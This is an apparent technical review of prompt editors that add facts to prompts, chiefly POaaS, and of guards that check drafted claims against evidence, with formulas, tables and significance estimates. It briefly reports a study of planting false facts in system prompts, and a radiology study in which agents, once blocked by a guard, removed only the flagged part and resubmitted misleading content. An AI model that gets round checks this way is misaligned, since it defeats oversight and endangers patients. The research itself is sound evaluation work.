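The best evidence for such a block is that it helps preserve a fact's origin. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a tagged block of the system prompt. When an unmodified Qwen3-8B followed one of these facts, it almost always named the prompt as the source in its answer or its reasoning. A reader who sees that the fact came from the prompt can at least question it. But the effect depends on the model's training. Sutradhar and Roger wanted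 models to treat the facts as their own knowledge, and after they trained the model on documents about ten thousand other facts, it often used a tagged fact without mentioning the tag.

Whether a label reduces errors is less clear. Bronder also wrapped the tool result in fields that marked it as unchecked and urged caution. The model adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials with the wrapper and 14 of 24 without it. When the record was correct, the wrapper cut right answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The experiment was small and changed several things at once, but it shows that a warning can reduce right answers without making the model less likely to adopt wrong information.

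Other warnings had similar limits. In Han and colleagues' tests, a system prompt with a general warning about misinformation made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less susceptible to it, but made no significant difference to four open models. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts discouraging deference to the user also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

A more specific note may work better. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked yes-or-no questions against a database of facts and appended "This question contains a false premise" only when they found a conflict. This raised accuracy for all six models, from 83.8% to 92.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 92.4% to 95.2% for Qwen2.5. When every question instead carried a warning that it might contain a false premise, GPT-4o-mini did as well, but Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.7%.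 The comparison unfairly favors the specific note, though, because the correct answer to every question with a false premise was "no".

Giving the target model a way to check the fact may be more useful than telling it to be careful. In a separate run of Bronder's task, Claude Opus 5 had access to a reliable lookup tool. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the right code every time, including the 96 in which the prompt contained a wrong one. Including the page address in the block gives a target model with web access a similar way to check, provided the page is up to date. The block's heading should also avoid words like "verified", since Kumar and Chopra found that such endorsements made wrong answers more persuasive.

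## How does a complete editor with a grounding guard work?

POaaS ("prompt optimization as a service") appears to be the only published prompt editor that drafts facts and then checks them with a guard before they reach the target model. Shim and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at FEVER, a workshop on automated fact-checking. They tested it with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

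The design is a reaction to an older method that searches many candidate instructions for one that scores well on a task, then puts it in front of every prompt. Shim and colleagues ran three optimizers of this kind, with the small model doing the searching itself on a limited budget. The instructions they found added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to each prompt and lowered the 3B model's average accuracy from 63.7% to between 48.8% and 59.8%. POaaS edits each prompt separately, which adds 48 tokens on average and takes about a second.

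### Three specialists and a merger

POaaS has three specialists, each of which is a Llama model with a small set of extra trained weights:

- The Cleaner fixes typos, spacing and punctuation. A guard rejects its edits if they add new content or remove a constraint.
- The Paraphraser rewrites unclear wording. A guard rejects or repairs its edits if they change the meaning or bring in new facts.
- The Fact-Adder writes up to three short factual statements, with a limit of 120 tokens for all of them together, or outputs NONE. Its grounding guard removes unsupported statements and returns NONE if no high-confidence facts remain.

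Only the Fact-Adder is allowed to add information. In the tests, it and the target model were both Llama models, so it may well have made the same mistakes as the target. Kawada and Kellis found such shared mistakes more damaging than random ones.

A merger combines the specialists' outputs into one prompt and puts the facts at the front. It strips remarks such as "Here is the rewrite" and rejects any edit that removes the question mark from a question. If the prompt contains worked examples, the merger keeps them word for word and allows edits only to the final question.

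The merger also has an answer-leakage filter, because the Fact-Adder is meant to supply background, not solve the problem. The filter rejects added text that contains phrases like "the answer is", reasoning markers like "step 1", or a bare option letter or number that is likely to be the solution. It checks only for these patterns, so an answer worded as an ordinary statement can get through. For example, if someone asks whether the ferry runs on Sundays, "There are no Sunday sailings" fully answers the question but contains none of the patterns.

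### The scores that decide whether to edit

Before calling any specialist, POaaS scores the prompt from 0 to 1 on typos, completeness, fluency and clarity. It computes these scores with simple rules and no language model, so the step takes little compute. Higher scores are better, except for typos.

| Score | Starts at | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0 | +0.04 for each suspected misspelling, up to 0.32; +0.05 for a question with no question mark; +0.05 for text almost all in capitals or all in lower case; +0.08 for many very short words |
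| Completeness | 1 | −0.25 for fewer than 5 words, or −0.15 for 5 to 9; −0.10 for fewer than 15 words with no cue such as "explain"; −0.10 for a vague template such as "what is X" |
| Fluency | 1 | −0.25 for fewer than 3 words; −0.15 for a repeated pair of words; −0.10 for a longer prompt that starts in lower case |
| Clarity | 1 | −0.15 for repetitive vocabulary; −0.10 for opening with a word like "it" or "this"; −0.08 for more than 200 words |

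A single quality score, *q*, combines the four:

*q* = 1 − max( typo, [0.70 − completeness]₊, [0.80 − fluency]₊, [0.70 − clarity]₊ )

The notation [*z*]₊ means *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Completeness, for instance, lowers *q* only by the amount it falls short of 0.70. The skip gate passes the prompt on unedited when *q* is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20.

If the gate lets a prompt through for editing, a router picks the specialists. Its thresholds are 0.30 for typos, 0.70 for completeness and 0.80 for fluency, which presumably correspond to the Cleaner, the Fact-Adder and the Paraphraser.

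### Four places where the system can add nothing

A prompt can leave POaaS without any added facts for several reasons, and they have different effects on the rest of the prompt.

| Where | Trigger | What the target model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Skip gate | The prompt scores well enough | The original prompt |
| Fact-Adder | The drafting model outputs NONE | A prompt with no added facts, though another specialist may have edited it |
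| Grounding guard | No high-confidence fact is left after the check | The same |
| Merger | Every candidate edit fails a filter | The original prompt |

The router may also leave the Fact-Adder out, and the merger may reject the facts but keep a corrected spelling.

A NONE from the Fact-Adder and a NONE from the guard look identical to the target model, but a designer would want to count them separately. The Fact-Adder returns NONE when it has nothing to add, while the guard returns NONE when it rejects a draft. If nearly all the NONEs came from the Fact-Adder, the guard would be rejecting few drafts, either because the drafts were good or because it was letting bad ones through.

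Falling back to the original prompt also discards edits that would have helped. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) shows how large the loss can be on a related task, where an optimizer writes one instruction for a whole set of questions. The study included a gate that restored the initial prompt if the optimized ones made results worse on validation items. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the gate did so in four of nine runs. The average share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 50% to 61% with the gate and 72% to 78% without it.

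The gate was also sensitive to chance. In three runs on another test, HotpotQA, the initial prompt failed the gate's rule when compared against itself, because one or two answers had flipped. POaaS decides prompt by prompt, so a wrong fallback loses one edit rather than a whole task's edits. But its merger also relies on fixed cut-offs, so it rejects a good edit that falls just over one.

### The length and drift limits on a short prompt

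The merger limits how far an edit can move from the original prompt. The prompt "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie." shows how tight these limits are. It follows the standard wording of FActScore, one of the factuality tests that Shim and colleagues used.

The length cap limits the edited prompt to 2.4 times as many characters as the original. The Curie prompt has 29 characters, so the edited version can have 69, which leaves 40 for the facts and any line break or bullet mark. "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist" has 39 characters and just fits with a line break if it has no full stop. "She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" has 45 and does not fit. The allowance of three facts and 120 tokens therefore has no practical effect on a prompt this short. At about four characters per token, 120 tokens of facts would fit only if the original prompt had at least roughly 340 characters.

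Drift is the second limit. It measures how much the text has changed, and is defined as 1 minus a similarity score:

similarity = 0.5 · *S*seq + 0.3 · *S*jac + 0.2 · *S*tok

The first term, *S*seq, is the matching ratio from Python's standard *difflib* module, which the Python documentation defines as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. The second term, *S*jac, measures the overlap in three-character sequences (weighted 0.6) and in pairs of neighbouring words (weighted 0.4). The third, *S*tok, measures the overlap in single words, and common words like "of" count for a fifth as much as others.

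Suppose the merger puts "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist" in front of the prompt. All 29 original characters still match, and the two texts have 29 + 69 = 98 characters in total, so *S*seq is 58/98, or 0.59.

| Term | Similarity | Weight | Added drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching ratio | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Character sequences and word pairs | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Single words | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
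| Total | | | 0.42 |

The total rises to about 0.45 if the code treats "Curie" and "Curie." as different words.

For uncorrupted prompts, POaaS has a general drift limit of 0.18 and rejects any candidate that exceeds it. If the limit applies to the merged prompt, the matching ratio alone is enough to put the Curie prompt over it. The same is true for a prompt of any length when the addition fills the length cap. Such an addition is 1.4 times as long as the original, so the drift from the matching ratio is 0.5 × 1.4/3.4, or about 0.21. (For texts of 200 characters or more, the Python tool ignores very frequent characters by default, which can change the figure.) Even a fact as short as "She was Polish" would give the Curie prompt a drift of about 0.26, which is also over the limit.

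It makes more sense to read the limit as covering only the outputs of the Cleaner and the Paraphraser, which also have stricter limits of their own. The published list gives no drift limit for the Fact-Adder. Only the length cap, the leakage filter and the grounding guard would then restrain added facts.

The drift score cannot measure whether an added fact is true, so "Marie Curie was a botanist and chemist" would score much the same as the correct version. POaaS also raises the score when an edit loses too many numbers, quotations, web addresses or names from the original prompt. This penalty protects what the user wrote, but it does not apply to invented numbers in added facts.

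### The published gate would skip almost everything

Under the published formulas, the Curie prompt would not reach these limits because the skip gate would pass it on first. The prompt has seven words and no cue for detail, so its completeness score is 0.75, or 0.65 if "Tell me a bio of" counts as a vague template. The shortfall is therefore at most 0.05, and with no misspellings, *q* is at least 0.95, far above the 0.75 needed to skip.

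The same thing happens to every prompt with a typo score below 0.20:

- Completeness starts at 1, and its penalties can add up to at most 0.45. It cannot fall below 0.55, so its shortfall from 0.70 is never more than 0.15.
- Fluency cannot fall below 0.75, because a prompt of one or two words is too short to earn the other two penalties. Its shortfall from 0.80 is never more than 0.05.
- Clarity cannot fall below 0.67, which is a shortfall of 0.03.

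If the typo score is below 0.20, then everything inside the max is below 0.20 and *q* is above 0.80, so both conditions for skipping hold. The other three scores therefore don't affect the gate. A prompt with no suspected misspellings has a typo score of at most 0.18, so the gate always skips it.

Vague prompts score high under these rules. "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" and "Ruleta Casino" both get a *q* of 0.95, provided they match none of the misspelling patterns.

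So the Fact-Adder, as published, would not run on clean prompts. Yet Shim and colleagues report that it improves accuracy on those prompts, and that POaaS raises scores on FActScore, where every prompt has the same form as the one about Marie Curie. The router's threshold is also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy gains. If the Fact-Adder runs only when completeness is below 0.70, the published penalties limit it to prompts of fewer than ten words, and nearly all the school maths problems in the accuracy tests are longer.

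The results on damaged prompts are just as hard to explain. Shim and colleagues damaged prompts by deleting whole words or replacing them with others. Neither change produces misspellings, so the published gate would skip most of these prompts too, and the Cleaner would have little chance to repair them.

The reported average of 1.4 specialist calls per prompt, which includes skipped prompts, suggests that the running code differs from the published formulas. The code may subtract the full gap between completeness and 1, instead of the shortfall from 0.70. The Curie prompt would then have a *q* of 0.75 or 0.65, and the gate would let it through for editing. Or the misspelling patterns, which match features such as repeated letters and dropped vowels, may flag a lot of ordinary text. Either way, a designer who copied the published formulas would get an editor that leaves almost every prompt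 unchanged.

### How much the added facts helped

Shim and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). On clean prompts, POaaS raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 66.0% for the 3B model and from 70.1% to 71.5% for the 8B model.

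They then removed specialists to see what each one contributed. They label these scores as averages over six benchmarks, but the scores for the unedited prompts and the full system are identical to the three-benchmark averages, so they probably averaged over three.

| Average accuracy, % | 3B, clean | 3B, 10% of words deleted | 8B, clean | 8B, 10% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 63.7 | 45.8 | 70.1 | 51.4 |
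| Full POaaS | 66.0 | 52.8 | 71.5 | 58.2 |
| Without the Fact-Adder | 64.2 | 52.2 | 70.4 | 57.6 |
| Without the Paraphraser | 64.8 | 51.4 | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Without the Cleaner | 65.6 | 46.4 | 71.2 | 52.0 |
| Fact-Adder only | 65.6 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 51.8 |
| Paraphraser only | 65.0 | 46.6 | 70.8 | 52.2 |
| Cleaner only | 63.9 | 51.6 | 70.2 | 57.2 |

On clean prompts, the Fact-Adder looks like the most useful specialist. It produces 1.9 points of the 3B model's 2.3-point gain by itself, and removing it cuts the gain to 0.5 points. On damaged prompts it makes little difference, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the Cleaner.

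On clean prompts, the Cleaner helps slightly when used alone. But adding the Cleaner to the Paraphraser lowers the score from 65.0% to 64.2%, and adding it to the Fact-Adder lowers the score from 65.6% to 64.8%. Both drops also occur with the 8B model. Yet the Cleaner helps again when added to the other two specialists together. The specialists may interfere with each other in some complicated way, but differences of under a point could also be chance.

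### Could the gains be chance?

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited sample of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared very many pairs of language models on the same questions and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two scores:

SE ≈ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

where *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. With an accuracy of about 65% and 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for one benchmark. For the average of three benchmarks it is about 1.2 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before researchers call it statistically significant.

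By this rule, the 3B model's gain of 2.3 points falls just short of significance, and the 8B model's gain of 1.4 points falls well short. The Fact-Adder's contribution, measured by removing it from the full system, also falls well short, at 1.8 points for the 3B model and 1.1 for the 8B model. The improvement on damaged prompts is far too large to be chance. It is about 7 points, or more than five standard errors, when 10% of words are deleted, but the Fact-Adder accounts for only 0.6 of those points.

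The rule may be too harsh here. Wang's pairs were mostly different models, while POaaS compares one model with itself, and a prompt that the editor leaves alone should get the same answer both times. Fewer changed answers mean less noise. If *D* answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction, chance alone would produce a net change of about √*D*. For significance, the net gain must be about 1.96 times that, which gives a limit on how many answers could have switched:

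| Comparison on clean prompts | Gain | Net extra right answers out of 1,500 | Significant if fewer than this many switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| POaaS against no editing, 3B | 2.3 points | about 35 | 310 |
| POaaS against no editing, 8B | 1.4 points | 21 | 115 |
| With the Fact-Adder against without, 3B | 1.8 points | 27 | 190 |
| With the Fact-Adder against without, 8B | 1.1 points | about 17 | 70 |

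The averages do not show how many answers switched. The Fact-Adder helped both models, which counts in its favor, but the two results are not fully independent because both models answered the same questions.

Even if a gain were real, its cause would be uncertain. The added statements might supply background that the target model uses, as intended. They might also hint at the right option in a multiple-choice question without using any phrase the leakage filter checks for. Distinguishing these effects would require reading the statements.

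### What the factuality scores measure

POaaS also raised scores on three tests of factual accuracy (HaluEval, HalluLens and FActScore). The gains were between 2.0 and 5.4 points for the 3B model and 1.4 points for the 8B model. With 500 questions per test, the standard error is at most 2.2 points, so on a single test only gains near 5.4 points can be distinguished from noise.

GPT-5 gave each answer one label, "hallucinated" or "not_hallucinated". This is very different from the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023), which splits a biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. *FActScore* uses this method because a biography usually mixes true and false claims, which makes a single verdict on the whole text inadequate. The biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the 2023 study contained about 35 facts each,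 and Wikipedia supported 58% of those facts.

If a strict judge gives each biography a single label, a biography with one error in 35 facts gets the same label as one that is mostly invented. Reducing the errors from ten to two would not change the label. The judge would also favor short answers, since a biography with five facts has fewer chances to go wrong than one with 35. Min and colleagues warn that their own score has a similar bias, because it does not penalize a model for leaving things out.

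Their results also suggest that the Fact-Adder would be least reliable on obscure subjects. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and a small drafting model working from memory would presumably have the same weakness. A good Fact-Adder should therefore output NONE much more often for an obscure chemist than for Marie Curie. One part of HalluLens would test this directly, since it uses questions about things that do not exist, for which the Fact-Adder should always output NONE.

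All these scores measure the target model's answers, not the added facts. An answer still passes if the guard lets through a false fact that doesn't affect it, or if the guard blocks a useful fact that the target model had already learned.

### What the guard checks against

The published description of the grounding guard is a single sentence that does not define "unsupported" or explain what makes a fact "high-confidence". The listed default settings include values for the routing thresholds, the skip gate, the length cap and the Fact-Adder's size limits, but none for the guard.

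Shim and colleagues also do not describe retrieval at run time, which they leave to future work. They built a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and used it to make training data. They matched each training prompt with facts that shared its key words, and used NONE as the correct output when they found no good match. When a user types a prompt, the Fact-Adder relies on what it learned in training.

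So the guard may have no outside text to check most facts against. It might score each statement by the model's own confidence, search the training collection again, or compare the statement with the prompt. Comparing with the prompt could work for HaluEval questions, which come with a reference passage, but the request for a biography of Marie Curie contains nothing to check a fact against. If the guard relies on the model's confidence, it is not a grounding guard in the full sense, because it would pass any falsehood to which the model assigns high confidence.

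*REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that ties abstention to evidence. It helps people recall their own past conversations, so it answers questions rather than editing prompts. It searches the user's stored records and lets the model answer only from the best matches, with a citation to each record used. It declines if no record scores above a threshold or if the records do not entail the drafted answer. A prompt editor applying the same two rules to the ferry question would output NONE if the search found no timetable or if the timetable it found did not entail the drafted fact. In POaaS, the only explicit trigger of this kind is the lack of a matching fact during training.

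Shim and colleagues do not report how often the Fact-Adder or the guard returns NONE, how many unsupported facts the guard misses, or how many supported ones it rejects. They tested POaaS without each specialist, but did not test it without the guard or with a Fact-Adder trained without NONE examples. The Fact-Adder's gain on clean prompts is therefore the combined effect of the drafting model, its training and the guard. The guard might account for most of the gain, or it might block so many good facts that the system would do better without it.

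POaaS saves its inputs, intermediate outputs and merge decisions for every run, so the existing logs should be enough to count the NONEs at each stage. Counting misses and false rejections would take more work, since someone would have to collect the drafted facts before the guard checks them and judge each one against a source.

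## How does a guard check a drafted fact against evidence?

Other papers describe their checks in more detail than Shim and colleagues do for POaaS, but most of those checks are applied to answers, reports or rewritten documents. The same procedure should work on a fact drafted for a prompt, because it needs only a text and evidence to compare it with.

### One sentence with three claims

Suppose the editor combines its three ferry facts in one sentence: "My route is Northport to Gull Island, it has no Sunday sailings in winter, and a strike has stopped all sailings this weekend." The evidence is the booking and the timetable page, and neither mentions a strike.

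The guard first splits the sentence into claims to check separately. If it checked the sentence as a whole, it might accept the unsupported claim about the strike along with the rest. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly made this error, treating a multi-part statement as one unit and marking it as supported on partial evidence.

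Splitting can introduce errors. "It has no Sunday sailings in winter" can't be checked on its own, so the guard has to replace "it" with the route. If the guard also drops "in winter", the claim becomes broader than the timetable supports. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes splitters that lose names, and language models that create new compound claims while repairing old ones.

The guard then looks for evidence for each claim. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves fact-checking when each small claim comes with its own evidence, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse. A guard that compares all three claims with the same search results may therefore gain little from splitting. Splitting also helps some checkers more than others, according to earlier work cited in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal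 Claim Verification* (2025).

Next, the guard judges each claim. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) defines three possible relations between a document and a claim: the document supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it. In the paper's example, a news item reports that Apple shares reached a record high. The item supports the claim that the shares hit a record and contradicts the claim that they fell sharply. It does not address the claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise, though that claim may still be true.

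| Claim | Evidence found | Judgment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's route is Northport to Gull Island | Booking | Supported | Keep |
| That route has no Sunday sailings in winter | Timetable | Supported | Keep |
| A strike has stopped all sailings this weekend | None | Not addressed | Delete |

If the draft had listed a Sunday sailing at 10:40, the timetable would have contradicted it, and the guard could have corrected the claim using the timetable. The guard has nothing to replace the claim about the strike with, so it can only delete it. Bergeron and colleagues' checker merges "contradicted" and "not addressed" into one label, "hallucinated". That label is enough for a guard that only deletes claims, but it doesn't identify which ones could be repaired.

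The guard finally joins the surviving claims into a sentence, or returns NONE if none survived.

### Why repair is harder than deletion

A repaired claim is new text, so the guard has to check it again. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested repair on a related task, in which language models explained credit card recommendations. A program rejected claims that did not match the underlying data and returned them to the model with the specific errors for one more attempt.

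With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so the user got less verified information. A second attempt brought no clear gain.

A model may also repair the wrong part of a blocked statement. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write statements into simulated patient records, with a guard that blocked suspect statements and gave the reason. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs in which the guard correctly blocked something. In some cases, the agent removed only the part that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

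An editor can avoid both problems by deleting the claim.

### Matching names, numbers and dates

The simplest check looks for a claim's names, numbers and dates in the evidence. It is very fast and always gives the same result for the same input. It would catch an invented 10:40 departure, because that time isn't in the timetable. But it ignores meaning, so it would accept "There are Sunday sailings from Northport" because the names match, even though the timetable shows the opposite. The claim about the strike might also pass, because it contains no name or number to look up.

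Exact matching can be too strict as well. Gupta's program rejected "2400.0" because the data contained "2400.00". In a small study, all three human raters accepted four claims that the program had rejected, mainly for similar reasons. A guard can avoid these false rejections by converting numbers and dates to a standard form before comparing them.

Another weakness was that the program checked only the names, numbers and evidence that the model listed as used in each claim, and did not read the claim itself. In one case, the model put an unsupported phrase in a claim and left the lists empty. The program accepted the claim, but all three raters rejected it.

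A guard can instead extract these items from the text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system that finds dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern matching and uses a model that compares meaning for more complex statements. The system compares the source and the output in both directions, so it detects items missing from the output as well as unsupported ones. A prompt editor could use the same comparison to check that an edit has not dropped a date the user typed.

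Rules can also specify what kind of evidence a claim needs. For example, Gupta's program required a claim comparing two cards to cite a record of which card won in a spending category. After one repair attempt, all 841 of Sonnet's rejected claims broke a rule of this type, and only one also contained an unmatched number. Gupta warns against reading the rejection rates as rates of false statements, because an accurate claim can cite the wrong kind of record.

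### Copying the evidence word for word

An editor can avoid inventing facts by copying text instead of writing it. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system, VerbatimRAG, that returns only passages taken word for word from its sources.

A model asked to quote evidence still generates the words inside the quotation marks, so it can misquote. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a stricter method, in which the model switches between writing freely and copying. While copying, it can choose only tokens that continue an unbroken passage of the evidence. A closing bracket returns it to free writing.

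A looser method lets the model write a quotation and then compares it with the source. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses this method to extract rules from documents, and discards any rule whose quotation doesn't score above 0.85 for similarity to the source. This allows for small copying errors, but it might also let through a long quotation that is missing a "no".

The editor can copy a passage exactly and still choose the wrong one, such as a sentence from last year's timetable. It can also leave out a condition that the user may need, for example by copying "No sailings on Sundays" without the heading "Winter timetable".

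### Models that compare meaning

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage supports the claim. Some versions distinguish claims the passage contradicts from claims it does not address. An entailment classifier should catch the reversed timetable that exact matching would miss. But it may reject "My route has no Sunday sailings in winter" if it checks one passage at a time, because that claim depends on both the booking and the timetable. Bergeron and colleagues point out that older classifiers give no reasons, so a user cannot see which passage led to the result.

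Bergeron and colleagues' alternative, HalluGuard, is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It reasons about a document and a claim, then outputs a label and a justification that cites the document. To train it, they had a larger model write grounded and hallucinated claims, in equal numbers, about 86,024 web documents. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then each judged the claims. After filtering out unreliable examples, they trained HalluGuard to prefer the 32-billion-parameter model's responses.

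Without written reasoning, HalluGuard's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on grounded and hallucinated claims) fell from 75.7% to 67.6% across a set of benchmarks.

On one of these benchmarks, RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinated claims. It also wrongly flagged 1,396 grounded claims. This was only 9% of the grounded claims, but grounded claims were so much more common than hallucinated ones that they made up 59% of everything it flagged. An editor that drafted a similar mix of claims and deleted everything HalluGuard flagged would lose about 14 supported facts for every 10 unsupported ones it removed.

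A designer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the fact. This needs no training, and the prompt can define support however the task requires. But the result depends heavily on how the judge works through the task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *What to Edit Next*, with a system that suggests image edits in Alibaba's Qwen App. Suggesting "remove the hat" is useless if the picture has no hat, but a judge that reads the suggestion first may treat the hat as present.

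Zhang and colleagues therefore had the judge describe the image before reading any suggestions. The judge then listed what each suggestion needed the image to contain and checked for those things separately. This method caught 78.7% of the suggestions that did not fit the image and wrongly rejected 0.6% of the excellent ones. The same model judging in a single pass caught 47.5% and wrongly rejected 22.2%. Several steps changed at once, so the order alone may not explain the improvement. A text guard could likewise list what the evidence establishes about the ferry before it reads the draft.

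The judge must also see the evidence. Gupta asked GPT-4o which of two explanations was more useful but didn't show it the data behind them. In 83% of calls, it chose whichever explanation came first. When its choice did not depend on the order, it usually preferred the explanation written without the detailed data.

A stronger checker is not always better. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of their agents, serious errors did not fall further, and about 70% of the blocks were still unnecessary. They suspect that the remaining errors came from misleading documents that seemed to support the statements.

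### GSAR: one score from several claims

Some systems combine the judgments on individual claims into a score for the whole text. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes one that checks reports on computer failures rather than prompts. A language model labels each claim in a report as grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim offers another explanation that does not conflict with the grounded claims.

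Each claim also has a weight for the kind of evidence behind it. The default is 1.00 for a direct match with a tool's output and 0.60 for an inference. If *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the total weights of the four types, in the order above, the score is

*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

where *ρ* is a penalty for contradictions, set to 0.5 by default. A report with a score of at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. From 0.65 up to 0.80, the system rewrites the summary, and below 0.65 it investigates again.

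Kamelhar gives an example with five claims:

| Claim | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | 1.00 |
| Requests dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A regional network problem is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted by a log | 0.60 |

The score is 2.80/3.70, or about 0.76, so the system rewrites the summary.

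This formula would work poorly for a grounding guard. If the last claim were merely unsupported, the score would be 0.70, so a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an unsupported one. The network problem also raises the score, although nothing in the example shows that it happened. Counting it as ungrounded would lower the score to 0.53 and trigger a new investigation.

The complementary type had a large effect in one of Kamelhar's tests, which used 200 claims from FEVER, a collection of statements that people had checked against Wikipedia. With Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, 100 claims scored high enough to pass. When Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded, only 18 passed. Of the claims that people had labeled as lacking enough evidence, Opus had classed 44% as complementary. Kamelhar presents the drop from 100 to 18 as an argument for the complementary type, but a prompt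 editor that used it would add many facts its evidence did not support.

An overall score can also hide one bad claim among several good ones. If the two supported ferry claims have weights of 0.95 and the unsupported strike claim has 0.60, the sentence scores 0.76 and needs a rewrite. Adding another supported claim, such as the departure port's address, raises the score to 0.83, and the text passes with the strike still in it. A guard that judges each claim separately and deletes the unsupported ones avoids this problem.

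### PAVE: a support score with revision

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks answers rather than prompts, but it splits the evidence instead of the draft. Given a question and retrieved passages, a language model first extracts short facts relevant to the question and drafts an answer from them. With a separate prompt, a model then scores how well the facts support the answer, from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system returns the draft; otherwise, it revises the draft and returns the new version.

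Huang and colleagues tested parts of the system with GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, and SQuAD, which asks for short answers found in a passage.

| Version | PubMedQA accuracy | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| RAG with support scoring | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| Full PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

Support scoring over whole passages added about one point. Most of the improvement appeared only when the system also extracted facts, which suggests that a judge works better with short statements than with long passages. But Huang and colleagues did not test fact extraction alone, so the scoring may have contributed little to the full system's gain. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the typical answer shrank from 71 tokens to 2, the same length as the reference answers. Some of the large gain on SQuAD may therefore come from answering in the expected form.

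PAVE does not score the revised answer before returning it. A prompt editor would need to check the revision and output NONE if it also failed.

### Fixed rules and instructions together

Rewriting a résumé is closer to prompt editing, because the system changes a person's own text and may add details in their name. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, describe a résumé rewriter with five layers of protection:

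- Release dates in the prompt discourage the model from adding software that did not exist when the person held the job.
- A program detects cloud computing providers that the original job description did not mention, and restores the original text if it finds any.
- Another program counts jobs and bullet points, and rejects rewrites that lose too many.
- Written instructions forbid changes to education details and the invention of companies.
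- A second language model accepts or rejects the rewrite.

After three failed attempts, the system merges the best rewrite with the original. The merge restores missing jobs and bullet points and drops any job that does not match one in the original. However, invented bullet points can remain under a real job.

The cloud rule is the easiest to adapt. It subtracts the providers named in the original from those named in the rewrite, and treats any that remain as additions. A prompt editor could do the same with all names, subtracting those in the user's prompt and the evidence. Some names are ambiguous, however, such as "lambda", which can be an Amazon service or a Python term. Indukuri and Agrawal's program therefore counts a provider as named only if the text contains the provider's name or at least two of its services, so it would miss a single invented "SageMaker".

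Three experiments tested the system on 25 invented résumés, varying the layers, the model and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). The table shows the average number of errors detected per résumé in the main conditions.

| Model and temperature | No protection | Instructions only | All five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1.0 | 1.80 | not tested | 0.24 |
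| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 5.36 | not tested | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0 | 4.44 | not tested | 0.12 |

Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that fixed rules help most with weaker models and at higher temperatures, where instructions alone fail. But this is an inference, because they tested instructions alone only once, with GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, and detected no errors. The best support for it is that software from the wrong period appeared once at temperature 0 and four times at 1.0, even with every layer active. The prompt includes the release dates that should prevent this error, so the model may have followed them less reliably at the higher temperature, though the difference is only three errors.

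The totals also overstate what the rules achieved. Most errors in the unprotected rewrites were foreign cloud providers, and the same program removed them and then counted any that remained. If it failed to recognise a provider, that provider stayed in the résumé uncounted. Release-date errors are more informative because a separate program counted them. They fell by 50% to 95%.

### Should a rule be able to overrule the judge?

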